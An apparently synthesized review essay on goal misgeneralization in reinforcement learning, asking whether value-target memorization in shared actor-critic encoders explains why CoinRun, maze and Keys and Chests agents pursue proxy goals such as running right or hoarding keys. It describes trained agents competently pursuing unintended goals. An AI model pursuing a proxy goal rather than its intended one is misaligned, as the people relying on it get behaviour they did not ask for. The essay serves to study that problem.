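# Does memorizing value targets make reinforcement learning agents pursue proxy goals?

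## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial, error and reward. CoinRun is a platform video game that researchers use to study it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin, the only source of reward, was always at the right-hand end. They then moved the coin elsewhere. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

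They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent still acts capably under changed conditions, but it pursues a *proxy goal*, which matches the intended goal in training and differs from it elsewhere. An agent that fell into the first pit would show a *capability failure* instead, because it would no longer act competently towards any goal.

It is less clear why agents pursue the proxy. One suggested cause is the value function, the part of the agent that predicts future reward but does not choose actions. It is trained to match many numbers, called value targets, and a network may do this by memorizing its training levels. If the part that chooses actions relies on what the network has memorized, the agent may behave wrongly when the levels change. The question is whether this helps to explain why agents pursue proxy goals, or whether the CoinRun agent would have learned to run right anyway.

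### Actor, critic and encoder

A *policy* gives, for each state of the game, a probability for every available action. The part of the agent that computes it is the *actor*. A *value function* gives the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps following its policy $\pi$, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^{l}\,r_{t+l}\Big]$$

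Here $r_{t+l}$ is the reward $l$ steps after time $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay. The *critic* is the part of the agent that estimates this quantity.

The critic helps train the actor. A reward often arrives long after the actions that led to it, and Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, describe value functions as a way to judge an action before the delayed reward arrives. The learning algorithm compares what followed an action with what the critic had predicted. The difference is an estimate of the action's *advantage*, and when it is positive, the algorithm makes the action more probable. After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic.

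The actor and critic both take a screen image as input. The *encoder* is the set of layers that turn such an observation into the features that later layers use. In games played from pixels, the actor and critic commonly share one encoder and differ only in the small output layers, or heads, on top of it. Moon, Lee and Song (2022) point out in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that sharing saves memory and training time, and that features learned for one purpose can serve the other. The CoinRun agent's actor and critic shared a single convolutional network, the usual kind for images.

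Its learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. When actor and critic share weights, PPO maximizes a single combined objective:

$$L(\theta)=L^{\text{policy}}(\theta)-c_1\big(V_\theta(s_t)-V_t^{\text{targ}}\big)^2+c_2\,S(\theta)$$

The first term improves the policy, the second penalizes the critic's squared error, and the third, an entropy bonus, keeps the agent trying varied actions. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the relative weights of the terms, and $\theta$ stands for all the network's parameters, including the encoder's. Each encoder update therefore sums the gradients from the policy loss and the value loss. The encoder can learn a feature purely because it helps the critic predict, even if no action should depend on it. With separate encoders, the value loss would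 not affect the actor's features, and the robotics experiments in the original PPO paper used separate networks.

So the critic can affect the actor through the advantage estimates, which determine which actions become more probable, and through the encoder. The claim under test is about the effect through the encoder.

### Where the value target comes from

The term $V_t^{\text{targ}}$ is the *value target*, the number that training pulls the critic's prediction towards. Nobody knows the true value of a state in a game like CoinRun, so the algorithm has to build the target out of play. The simplest recipe takes one observed reward and adds the critic's own estimate for the next state:

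$$r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

This is the one-step target of *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, and the use of the critic's own estimates inside its targets goes by the name of *bootstrapping*. A *Monte Carlo target* does without it and adds up only the rewards that actually followed:

$$G_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\gamma^{l}\,r_{t+l}$$

Between them lies the $\lambda$-return. It takes the target that uses $k$ observed rewards before bootstrapping, for every $k$, and averages them with weights that fall off geometrically:

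$$G_t^{\lambda}=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge 1}\lambda^{k-1}\Big[\sum_{l=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{l}r_{t+l}+\gamma^{k}V(s_{t+k})\Big]$$

At $\lambda=0$ only the one-step target remains, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 the average becomes the Monte Carlo target. Observed returns vary more from run to run than bootstrapped targets, but bootstrapped targets inherit the critic's errors. The choice can make little practical difference. In their 2015 work on simulated robots, Schulman and colleagues tried both the $\lambda$-return and the Monte Carlo target for the critic and noticed no difference in performance. However, they were studying how well the robots learned to move, not how well the critic's features transferred to new environments.

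The paper that introduced PPO leaves the choice of value target open. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports that the official code adds the estimated advantage to the critic's earlier prediction, which amounts to a $\lambda$-return. Moon and colleagues write the target the same way when they describe PPO for games in the same family as CoinRun. The published settings for the CoinRun agent give $\lambda=0.95$. If its code followed the same convention, which seems very likely, its critic learned from targets that relied heavily on bootstrapping. Some bootstrapping would have remained even at $\lambda=1$, because PPO collects play in segments of fixed length (256 steps here) and uses the critic to estimate the return beyond the end of each segment.

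### Memorizing and taking a shortcut

CoinRun is one of 16 games in Procgen. A program generates each game's *levels*, which are instances of the game with their own layout and appearance. Researchers usually train an agent on a fixed set of levels and test it on new ones, where two different things can go wrong.

*Value-target memorization* means fitting value targets through features particular to single states or levels, so that learning about one transfers little to others. Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from Ninja, another Procgen game. Two levels open on scenes that are equivalent except for their colour, and the agent should move right in both. A trained agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, with a reward of 10 at the end of each. The two opening states therefore have different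 values, yet nothing relevant to play in either scene shows which level is longer. To predict both values accurately, the critic has to use a feature that identifies the level, such as the background, which is black in the short level and blue in the long one.

At a discount of 0.999, the two openings would be worth about 9.76 and 9.51 (calculated from the step counts, not reported by Raileanu and Fergus). The difference is small, but a squared-error loss still trains the network to predict it. On the training levels the network can do this using the background colour, which doesn't help predict value in a new level.

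Memorization can also be finer-grained than relying on background colour. *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for networks that behave much like a lookup table, where an update for one state hardly changes the predictions for any other. Background colour may group together many states of the same level, but it does not carry over to other levels either.

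A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts success throughout training but stops doing so when conditions change. One example is the wall at the end of a CoinRun level, which stood beside the coin in all 100,000 training levels. A network that relies on the wall has learned a general rule without memorizing anything about individual levels. The rule also works well in new levels, as long as the coin stays at the end.

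Papers use the phrase "spurious correlation" for both memorization and proxy goals, which makes the two easy to confuse. Testing on new levels with the coin in its usual place separates them. An agent whose policy depends on memorized features should do worse there than on its training levels, whereas an agent that follows the wall should do about as well, and its shortcut shows only when the coin is moved.

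### A corridor with a coin at the end

Suppose a CoinRun level were just a flat corridor, with the agent 50 steps from a coin that lies against the end wall. The coin gives a reward of 10, and Langosco and colleagues list a discount of 0.999 among their training settings. If the agent is certain to reach the coin, the value of its present state is

$$10\times 0.999^{50}\approx 9.51$$

This figure is a calculation from their settings and does not appear in their paper. It is in the game's units of reward, but their agent trained on normalized rewards, so its critic would have fitted a number on a different scale.

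One critic could compute the value from the distance to the coin, and another from the distance to the wall. The two distances are the same in training, so both critics predict 9.51 here and about 9.52 one step further on. Their errors are equal in every state of every training level, so minimizing the value loss cannot favour either critic.

Changing how the target is computed doesn't separate the two critics either. The Monte Carlo target is 9.51 for both. The one-step target is 0.999 times the prediction for the next state, which is also 9.51 once that prediction is right, and before then it is wrong by the same amount for both. With $\lambda=0.95$, at most $0.95^{50}$, or about 8 per cent, of the weight in the $\lambda$-return for this state falls on the coin's actual reward, and the rest falls on the critic's own predictions along the way. This target therefore relies heavily on bootstrapping,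 but it does so equally whether the critic bases its predictions on the coin or on the wall. Since the target values are the same in both cases, the type of target can matter only if it affects which features the network learns while fitting them.

A memorizing critic would fit them as well. It might recognize this corridor by the pattern of its bricks and output 9.51 because that value has always accompanied the pattern. If we move the coin to within 10 steps of the agent and leave the wall where it was, the critic that uses the coin predicts about 9.90, and the one that uses the wall still predicts 9.51. The memorizing critic will probably stay near 9.51 too, as long as the bricks are familiar. In a corridor with new bricks, its prediction could be almost anything, while the other two would still base theirs on the coin and the wall.

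Real levels also contain enemies and saws. An agent that survives them only four times in five has an expected value near 7.6 instead of 9.51, a much bigger change than 50 steps of discounting can produce. Training the critic to predict value therefore encourages it to learn features that represent hazards. The actor needs these features too, so some of what the value loss adds to a shared encoder is useful to both.

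### The claim as three premises

The claim that value targets contribute to proxy goals depends on three premises, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

1. Regression on value targets makes encoders memorize. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD learning fits the uneven parts of the value function early and so discourages generalization between states. For tasks with dense rewards, where reward comes often, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likewise traces a growing tendency to memorize to "discontinuous and unstructured targets early in training".
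2. What is in the encoder for the critic's sake reaches the policy. This is Raileanu and Fergus's worry about shared encoders: features that identify a level, which only the critic needs, can end up steering the actor.
3. What reaches the policy makes a proxy goal more likely. It has to do more than make the agent clumsy in new levels.

The first two premises come from research on ordinary generalization, which tests how much reward an agent collects in new levels of the same game when the goal has not moved. The third premise has to connect that research to an agent that plays well but pursues the wrong goal, and the connection is not obvious. The features in the first premise are specific to single states or levels, while the wall is common to all of them. Memorization alone would seem to lead to capability failure, and Langosco and colleagues themselves expect agents whose training lacks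 diversity to memorize action sequences that fail when conditions change. The third premise therefore needs an explanation of how a network that has memorized so many particulars comes to favour a rule as general as "go right".

The rival account needs none of the three premises. On this account, the agent runs right because that is easier to learn than finding the coin, and nothing in its training distinguished the two.

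## Proxy goals observed in CoinRun and maze agents

Langosco and colleagues gave the original demonstrations of agents pursuing proxy goals in 2022, using altered versions of Procgen games. Other groups have since repeated some of these demonstrations and run larger tests. Both accounts have to explain how completely the agents ignore the intended goal and how many counterexamples in training it takes to change what they pursue.

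### When a low score counts as a wrong goal

An agent can score badly in a changed game without pursuing any wrong goal. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues give a CoinRun example of such a capability failure, in which a change of contrast corrupts the agent's view of the screen. Their definition of goal misgeneralization therefore requires both that the policy earns low reward in the test environment and that the pursuit of some goal explains its behaviour there better than an unoptimized policy would.

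To make the comparison precise, they work out the probability of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of one run, in two ways:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first sum runs over possible goals, each written as a reward function $R$, and the second over "devices" $d$, which are policies that nobody has optimized for anything. The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy counts as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average over the trajectories the policy produces in the test environment.

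The definition was checked on a 20 by 20 grid, using four kinds of trajectory constructed for the purpose. In the table, a lower number in the middle columns means the trajectory is more probable under the hypothesis.

| Constructed behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
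| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from a new start, following a memorized route only if it meets it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The wandering policy imitates an agent that has memorized a single route, and the calculation classes it as a device, so memorizing a route is not enough to produce goal misgeneralization. The claim about value targets has to explain behaviour like that in the second row, where the policy navigates well from any starting point but goes to the wrong place.

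These calculations are practical only in very small environments. Langosco and colleagues concede that in larger ones, a sensible prior over goals is hard to choose and the computation soon becomes intractable. For the video games, they instead watched the agent and looked for a plausible proxy goal that it pursued competently.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) also requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test environment. The paper provisionally takes this to mean that a little tuning would make the agent succeed. Under this stricter definition, an agent that would have to learn from scratch to recognize a coin away from the end wall would show a capability failure, however skilfully it ran to the right. What the encoder represents therefore affects how we should classify the failure, as well as what might have caused it.

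### Two conditions that leave the choice of goal open

Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be diverse enough for the agent to acquire robust capabilities, or the result would be a capability failure instead. There must also be a proxy, a wrong goal that earns high reward in training because it correlates with the intended goal there, but that no longer correlates with it in the test environment.

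The two conditions are not sufficient, because they do not determine which goal the agent learns. In CoinRun's training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the end both earn the full reward. Which of these the agent learns to do depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its learning algorithm to learn some solutions rather than others when several fit the data. Langosco and colleagues expect the bias to favour proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they depend on simpler features or because the agent achieves them more often. Under the value-target claim, the bias would have a different source.

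### Coin, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level, and touching the coin ends the episode (one play of a level). After 200 million training steps, the agent reliably reached the coin in its usual place. In test levels, where the coin was at a random accessible spot, the agent tended to run past it. This tendency was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

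"Reach the end" could mean either moving right or going to the wall. In a further test, the agent could walk through the wall. It kept moving right, although its critic gave the highest values to states just before the wall.

The second game is a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. The original version puts the cheese in a random place, but Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they tested the agent with the cheese in random places, it ignored the cheese and navigated to the corner. Each maze has different walls, so getting there takes more than a habit of pressing one key.

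In Keys and Chests, the proxy goal is collecting keys, which the agent needs to earn its reward. The agent moves through a maze and is rewarded only for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes even spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, displayed in the top right corner of the screen. It earned much less reward than in training.

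Collecting keys is a necessary step towards the intended goal, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to collect them because keys come more often than rewards. A critic could contribute to this behavior without memorizing anything. In the training levels, holding another key raises the reward an agent can expect, so even a perfectly accurate critic would produce positive advantage estimates for picking one up. The claim about encoders does not cover this effect, which would act through the advantage estimates.

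### Does the agent ignore the coin completely?

In the CoinRun test levels, the coin often lies on the agent's way to the end, so an agent that ignores the coin and runs right will often pick it up by accident. If an agent gets the coin in 59 per cent of levels, we can't tell whether it looks for the coin unless we also know how often an agent that ignores the coin would get it.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels where the coin had been moved. A policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down got it in 55.50 per cent. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error on the agent's figure is only about 0.2 percentage points (calculated from the paper's numbers), so the gap of 3.63 points is probably not due to which levels were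 drawn.

However, the two policies differ in skill as well as in any tendency to pursue the coin. A trained agent avoids monsters and lava and gets stuck less, so it runs into more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that this explains the whole gap. They also looked at how the agent played and found it moving right past the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

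The paper's comparison can't rule out a weak attraction to the coin. The paper's own proprietary algorithm, which it promotes, produced an agent that did turn back for coins and scored 71.70 per cent. The standard agent's score was more than a fifth of the way from the score for random movement to the score of this coin-seeking agent, which is too large a gain to attribute to skill without a better control.

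In their replication of CoinRun, Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin at the end of the level, then tested it with the coin invisible. This change removed only the sight of the coin and left the agent's skill at avoiding hazards unchanged. The agent earned nearly the same rewards as it did with a visible coin, which suggests that it ignored the coin completely and collected it only by accident.

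Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline, and their result points slightly the other way. They estimated how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would miss it and reach the end of the level. Their agent did this less often, even when every training level had the coin at the end, so seeing the coin may have influenced it somewhat. The measure is not conclusive because it counts only episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. The count would also fall if coins in unfamiliar places made the agent die or get stuck more often, even if the agent had no interest in the coin.

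The two results need not conflict, because the agents were different. Shah and colleagues used another learning algorithm, V-MPO, and gave their network a recurrent memory, which the original agent lacked. The comparisons show that the coin has little or no effect on where a standard agent goes. If there is a small effect, the encoder must still carry some information about the coin, and an explanation has to account for why the policy uses it so little.

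### How many counterexamples it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin in a random position in a growing share of the training levels. A share of 2 per cent (2,000 of 100,000 levels) greatly reduced how often the agent missed the coin and ran to the end, and larger shares reduced it further.

The critic in these agents still trained on the same kind of value target through the same shared encoder. If this way of training pushes agents towards proxy goals, a small number of counterexamples is enough to overcome most of that push in CoinRun. This fits the simpler account well, since it holds that the agent runs right only because it has seen no evidence against doing so. It doesn't refute the value-target claim, which could still help explain what the agent learns without counterexamples.

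Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level during training. Many of the training levels had the coin away from the end, but never far from it. They found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to pursue coins anywhere in the test levels, including areas where it had never met one in training.

The proxy goal was harder to remove in the corner maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because the corner was by then an imperfect guide to the cheese's location.

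The difference may arise because following the proxy loses more reward in CoinRun than in the maze. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin and stays at the end of the level loses the whole reward. When the region is small, a mouse that heads for the corner is already close to the cheese and can find it by sight over the last few squares. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a ten-step detour would reduce its reward by only about 1 per cent (again a calculation), so training would do little to stop it from heading for the corner first.

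### Larger tests from 2025 and 2026

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the corner maze and Keys and Chests as simpler grid games. They tested much smaller shares of counterexamples (levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal), down to 1 in 100,000. They were studying a training method that seeks out levels where the agent does badly, but they also trained agents with PPO on levels drawn from a fixed distribution. In both games, the agents trained on a fixed distribution pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 per cent of their training levels were counterexamples. In a third game, where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the proxy was to go to the dish, about 1 per cent was enough.

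So the 2 per cent that sufficed in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels separates the two goals. A policy that follows the proxy optimally everywhere still does as well as possible in the other levels, so its average return is at most $\alpha$ below the best possible. If training may stop at any policy whose return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, it may stop at this one when $\alpha\le\varepsilon$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen, but whether training actually ends with the proxy depends on inductive bias.

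Longer training should shrink the margin, and it helped a little in the dish game. With counterexamples in 0.1 per cent of levels, agents gradually stopped following the proxy after 200 million steps. With even fewer counterexamples, ordinary agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most versions of the alternative method did after 200 million.

The researchers also varied the size of the region around the corner where the cheese could be in the counterexample levels. Ordinary training gave low returns on unrestricted mazes at every region size. This test is harder than the earlier corner-region experiment because the remaining levels still had the cheese exactly in the corner.

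In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether what agents pursue outside training is consistent enough to count as a goal. They used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, 12 with one target and 96 with two in succession. Each agent then played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs from a set of 24 objects, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first.

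If an agent has stable preferences, a single score for each object should predict its choices. Brown and Young fitted these scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. Training did not require this consistency, and in most pairs the agent had trained on neither object. Most of its choices were therefore not mistakes, so the experiment measures how goals generalize but does not show that they generalize wrongly.

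The original CoinRun agent trained on a fixed set of 100,000 levels and could return to them many times. In the later experiments, Shah and colleagues drew on almost 100 million levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated a new batch for every round of PPO. Their agents had far less to gain from remembering individual levels, yet they still pursued the end of the level, the corner and the keys. Proxy goals therefore do not seem to depend on repeated exposure to the same levels. The value-target claim can still be true only if it refers to a finer kind of memorization, in which the network treats similar states as unrelated even when the levels are always new.

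## First premise: does learning from bootstrapped targets cause memorization?

To show how bootstrapping could cause memorization, Lyle and colleagues start with a simple critic, a lookup table with a separate entry for each state. TD and Monte Carlo targets lead this critic to the same final values, but the order in which its errors disappear depends on which targets it learns from. They argue that this order matters when the critic is a neural network, because learning about one state then changes the predictions for others.

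### Why TD learning fits sharp differences first

Suppose there are finitely many states and the policy $\pi$ stays fixed. The transition matrix $P^{\pi}$ lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step, and $R^{\pi}$ lists the expected rewards. The true values satisfy

$$V^{\pi}=R^{\pi}+\gamma P^{\pi}V^{\pi}$$

Lyle and colleagues treat learning as a continuous process in a time $t$, which stands for the number of small updates. Each prediction moves towards the average of its targets, which is the true value for Monte Carlo and $R^{\pi}+\gamma P^{\pi}V_t$ for one-step TD:

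$$\text{Monte Carlo:}\quad \frac{dV_t}{dt}=V^{\pi}-V_t\qquad\qquad \text{TD:}\quad \frac{dV_t}{dt}=R^{\pi}+\gamma P^{\pi}V_t-V_t$$

Replacing $R^{\pi}$ in the TD equation with $V^{\pi}-\gamma P^{\pi}V^{\pi}$ turns it into a statement about the error, $V_t-V^{\pi}$:

$$\frac{dV_t}{dt}=-(I-\gamma P^{\pi})(V_t-V^{\pi})$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Under Monte Carlo learning, the error in every state shrinks as $e^{-t}$. Under TD learning, the error in one state also depends on the errors in the states that follow it, so patterns of error across all the states are easier to track than the error in each state alone.

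The useful patterns are the eigenvectors of $P^{\pi}$. An eigenvector $v_i$ assigns a number to each state in such a way that taking the expected number at the next state only multiplies the whole pattern by a constant, its eigenvalue $\mu_i$. (Lyle and colleagues write $\lambda_i$, but $\lambda$ already stands for the parameter of the $\lambda$-return here.) If the matrix has enough real eigenvectors to build any pattern, the error is a weighted sum of them, and each weight $a_i$ changes independently of the others:

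$$a_i(t)=e^{-t(1-\gamma\mu_i)}\,a_i(0)$$

The eigenvalue also measures how sharply a pattern varies between successive states. Lyle and colleagues call a function smooth if the sum over states of $|V(x)-\mathbb{E}[V(x')]|$ is small, where $x'$ is the state after $x$. For an eigenvector, this sum is proportional to $1-\mu_i$. A pattern with eigenvalue 1 stays the same in expectation from one step to the next. With eigenvalue 0, the expected number at the next state is zero whatever the current state. With eigenvalue $-1$, the pattern flips its sign at every step. Sharper variation makes $1-\gamma\mu_i$ larger, so TD learning removes that part of the error faster.

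For example, suppose all of a critic's predictions are too high by 1, and the discount is 0.999. Its one-step targets are too high by 0.999, so each prediction differs from its target by only 0.001, and training hardly corrects it. If the errors instead alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ along the agent's path, each target is wrong in the opposite direction from its prediction, and the two differ by 1.999. The squared TD error is about four million times larger in the second case, although the predictions are equally far from the true values in both.

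### How far the rates differ

The table gives the rate at which each part of the error shrinks when the discount is 0.999. Under Monte Carlo learning, every part shrinks at a rate of 1.

| Pattern of error | Eigenvalue | One-step TD | $\lambda$-return, $\lambda=0.95$ | Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 1 |
| Changes slowly | 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.692 | 1 |
| Expected next value is zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
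| Flips sign at each step | −1 | 1.999 | 1.026 | 1 |
| Fastest rate divided by slowest | | about 2,000 | about 52 | 1 |

By $t=5$, Monte Carlo learning has removed more than 99 per cent of every pattern. One-step TD has removed the same share of the pattern with eigenvalue 0, but only 0.5 per cent of the constant error. TD is never more than twice as fast as Monte Carlo on any pattern, so it fits the sharp differences first mainly because it fits everything else so slowly.

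The column for $\lambda$-returns matters most for CoinRun, where the agent's settings gave $\lambda=0.95$. Lyle's thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, includes the learning equation for this type of target. It replaces $\gamma P^{\pi}$ with a weighted sum of its powers, and these powers have the same eigenvectors as $P^{\pi}$. Adding up the geometric series gives the rate for each pattern:

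$$1-(1-\lambda)\sum_{k\ge1}\lambda^{k-1}(\gamma\mu_i)^k=\frac{1-\gamma\mu_i}{1-\lambda\gamma\mu_i}$$

The right-hand side and the numbers in the table do not appear in the thesis. They are a calculation from its equation.

With these targets, only the nearly constant patterns lag far behind. A pattern with eigenvalue 0.9 shrinks about ten times more slowly under one-step TD than under Monte Carlo learning, but only about 1.4 times more slowly with $\lambda=0.95$. So if the order of fitting causes memorization, the effect should be much weaker in the CoinRun agent than in an agent that learns from one-step targets.

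### From the order of fitting to weaker generalization

In a lookup table, the critic reaches the true values regardless of the order. A neural network has no separate entry for each state, so an update for one state also changes its predictions for others. Lyle and colleagues call this effect *interference*. A network needs some interference to learn anything about a new state from the states it has seen.

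They first study interference that stays fixed during training. A function called a kernel specifies how much an update for one state changes the prediction for another. A smooth kernel spreads each update over similar states, which helps the learner pick up smooth patterns and extend them to new states. In ordinary regression, the learner picks up these patterns first. TD targets provide information about them late in training, so the learner has little to generalize from early on.

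Lyle and colleagues illustrated this with random walks on randomly generated graphs. They built a kernel from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors and trained it on some of the states. Adding more training states improved predictions for the rest when the targets were the true values, but not when the targets contained only the 20 least smooth eigenvectors. Targets that used only a few observed rewards before bootstrapping had a similar weakness.

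Another of their examples suggests why an agent might benefit from generalizing less. In a circle of 50 states with a single reward, they trained on 40 states and held out ten. With Monte Carlo targets, a kernel that generalized widely predicted the values of the held-out states better than a narrow one. With TD targets and a discount of 0.99, the wide kernel's predictions diverged. The narrow kernel remained stable, but it learned nothing about the held-out states and predicted zero for them. Bootstrapping feeds errors back into the targets, and wide generalization can amplify them.

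Real networks also change their features during training, so interference changes too. To study this, Lyle and colleagues take account of the fact that training proceeds in steps of a finite size $\alpha$. If $f(\theta)$ is the ordinary TD update to the network's parameters, the steps approximately follow the path

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=f(\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}f_1(\theta)$$

The correction $f_1$ is the *second-order effect*. One part penalizes large gradients of the TD loss, which favours flat regions where small parameter changes hardly alter the loss. The other part depends on whether the gradients for a state and its likely successor point in similar directions.

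This could discourage generalization because the network has to fit jagged early TD targets while the penalty pushes it towards a flat region. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network can do both by making the gradients for different states unrelated, so that an update for one state does not affect the others, as in a lookup table.

This part of the argument is much less secure than the result about lookup tables. Lyle and colleagues note that a preference for flat regions and aligned gradients seems to conflict with a tendency towards lookup-table behaviour, since aligned gradients would make states share more. They answer that jagged targets change the outcome, but this is an interpretation of the equation, which they don't prove. The thesis also says that the penalty's effect on interference in deep networks is hard to analyse in closed form. The paper prints the penalty term with a plus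 sign where the thesis has a minus, and the term is a penalty only with the minus sign.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that jagged targets have lasting effects. When Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rapidly varying functions and then on a real value function, the networks interpolated badly between the states in their training set. However, the researchers chose the jagged functions themselves, so this experiment doesn't show that TD learning produces targets jagged enough to do the same damage.

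### Measuring memorization with update rank

To measure how separately a network treats different states, Lyle and colleagues sample a set of transitions from an agent's experience. For each transition $i$, they take one training step from the current parameters $\theta$, which gives new parameters $\theta_i$, and record how the prediction changes at every sampled state $x_j$:

$$A_{ij}=V_{\theta_i}(x_j)-V_{\theta}(x_j)$$

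In a lookup table, each step changes only one state's prediction, so the matrix $A$ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and its rank is as high as possible. If the network had a single parameter, each step would change all the predictions in the same pattern, and the rank would be 1. The *update rank* approximates this rank by counting the singular values of $A$ that are at least a tenth of the largest. Each singular value measures the strength of one independent pattern of change. For an actor, the entries of $A$ record changes in the action probabilities instead of changes in value.

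Lyle and colleagues first trained a deep Q-network (DQN) on Atari 2600 video games. A DQN estimates the value of each available action and chooses the best. In games with frequent rewards, the update rank rose well above that of a randomly initialized network, and the matrices came to resemble those of a lookup table. Without rewards, the update rank stayed low. Agents that predicted a whole distribution of returns showed a similar pattern.

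The Atari results fit the theory, since frequent rewards make the early targets more uneven. But they don't separate the effect of bootstrapping from the difficulty of the value function, because a game with no reward also has nothing to predict. Lyle and colleagues also trained fresh networks on the outputs of finished Atari agents. The update rank started low and rose during training, even when the targets were fixed. Networks that learned advantages had a much lower update rank than those that learned values. Some of the tendency to separate states may therefore come from fitting values, with or without bootstrapping.

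The Procgen measurements come from agents more like the CoinRun agent. Lyle and colleagues trained agents on 10 levels of each game, using either PPO with a shared network or DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus's agent with separate actor and critic networks. DAAC's critic had a markedly higher update rank than the other networks early in training in every game, and often throughout training. In several games, including BigFish, Heist and Miner, the actor had a lower update rank early in training when it did not share a network with the critic.

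This supports the premise that learning to predict values leads a network to treat states more separately than learning a policy does. It is weaker evidence about bootstrapping, because the experiment had no critic that learned from Monte Carlo targets. The comparison is also imperfect, since the matrix measures changes in probabilities for actors and changes in value for critics. In some games, the actors' update rank eventually overtook that of DAAC's critic.

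Update rank is also measured only on states the agent has already visited, so a high rank suggests poor generalization to new levels but doesn't demonstrate it. Lyle and colleagues came closest to a test on new levels when they trained fresh networks to imitate finished PPO policies. This reduced the gap between training and test performance in many games and did not widen it in the others.

### Interference in TD and supervised learning

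An earlier paper, *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (Bengio, Pineau and Precup, 2020), compared TD learning with supervised learning more directly. It measured interference as the inner product of the gradients of a network's output at two inputs. The product is large and positive when a change to the network's weights that raises the output for one input also raises it for the other.

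They turned image classification into a game so they could use the same images and network designs for both kinds of learning. At first, the agent saw only a small window in the centre of an image. It could move the window to reveal more or guess the image's class, and the game ended after a correct guess or 20 steps. They trained value-learning agents on this game and classifiers on the whole images, varying the size of the network and the number of training images.

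With enough training data, the value-learning agents with lower interference tended to have a larger gap between training and test performance, so low interference in TD learning was more often a sign of memorization than of good generalization. Among the classifiers, lower interference went with a smaller gap.

Bootstrapping may not explain all of this difference. Bengio and colleagues also trained networks on two ordinary regression tasks, predicting robot-arm data and house prices. When they pooled the results across all amounts of data, regression looked more like TD learning than like classification, although the correlations for both were too weak to show a clear trend. Predicting numbers with a squared-error loss could therefore account for part of what they saw in the value-learning agents, though at fixed amounts of data, regression sometimes looked more like classification. In nearly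 all their experiments, the generalization gap depended mostly on the amount of training data.

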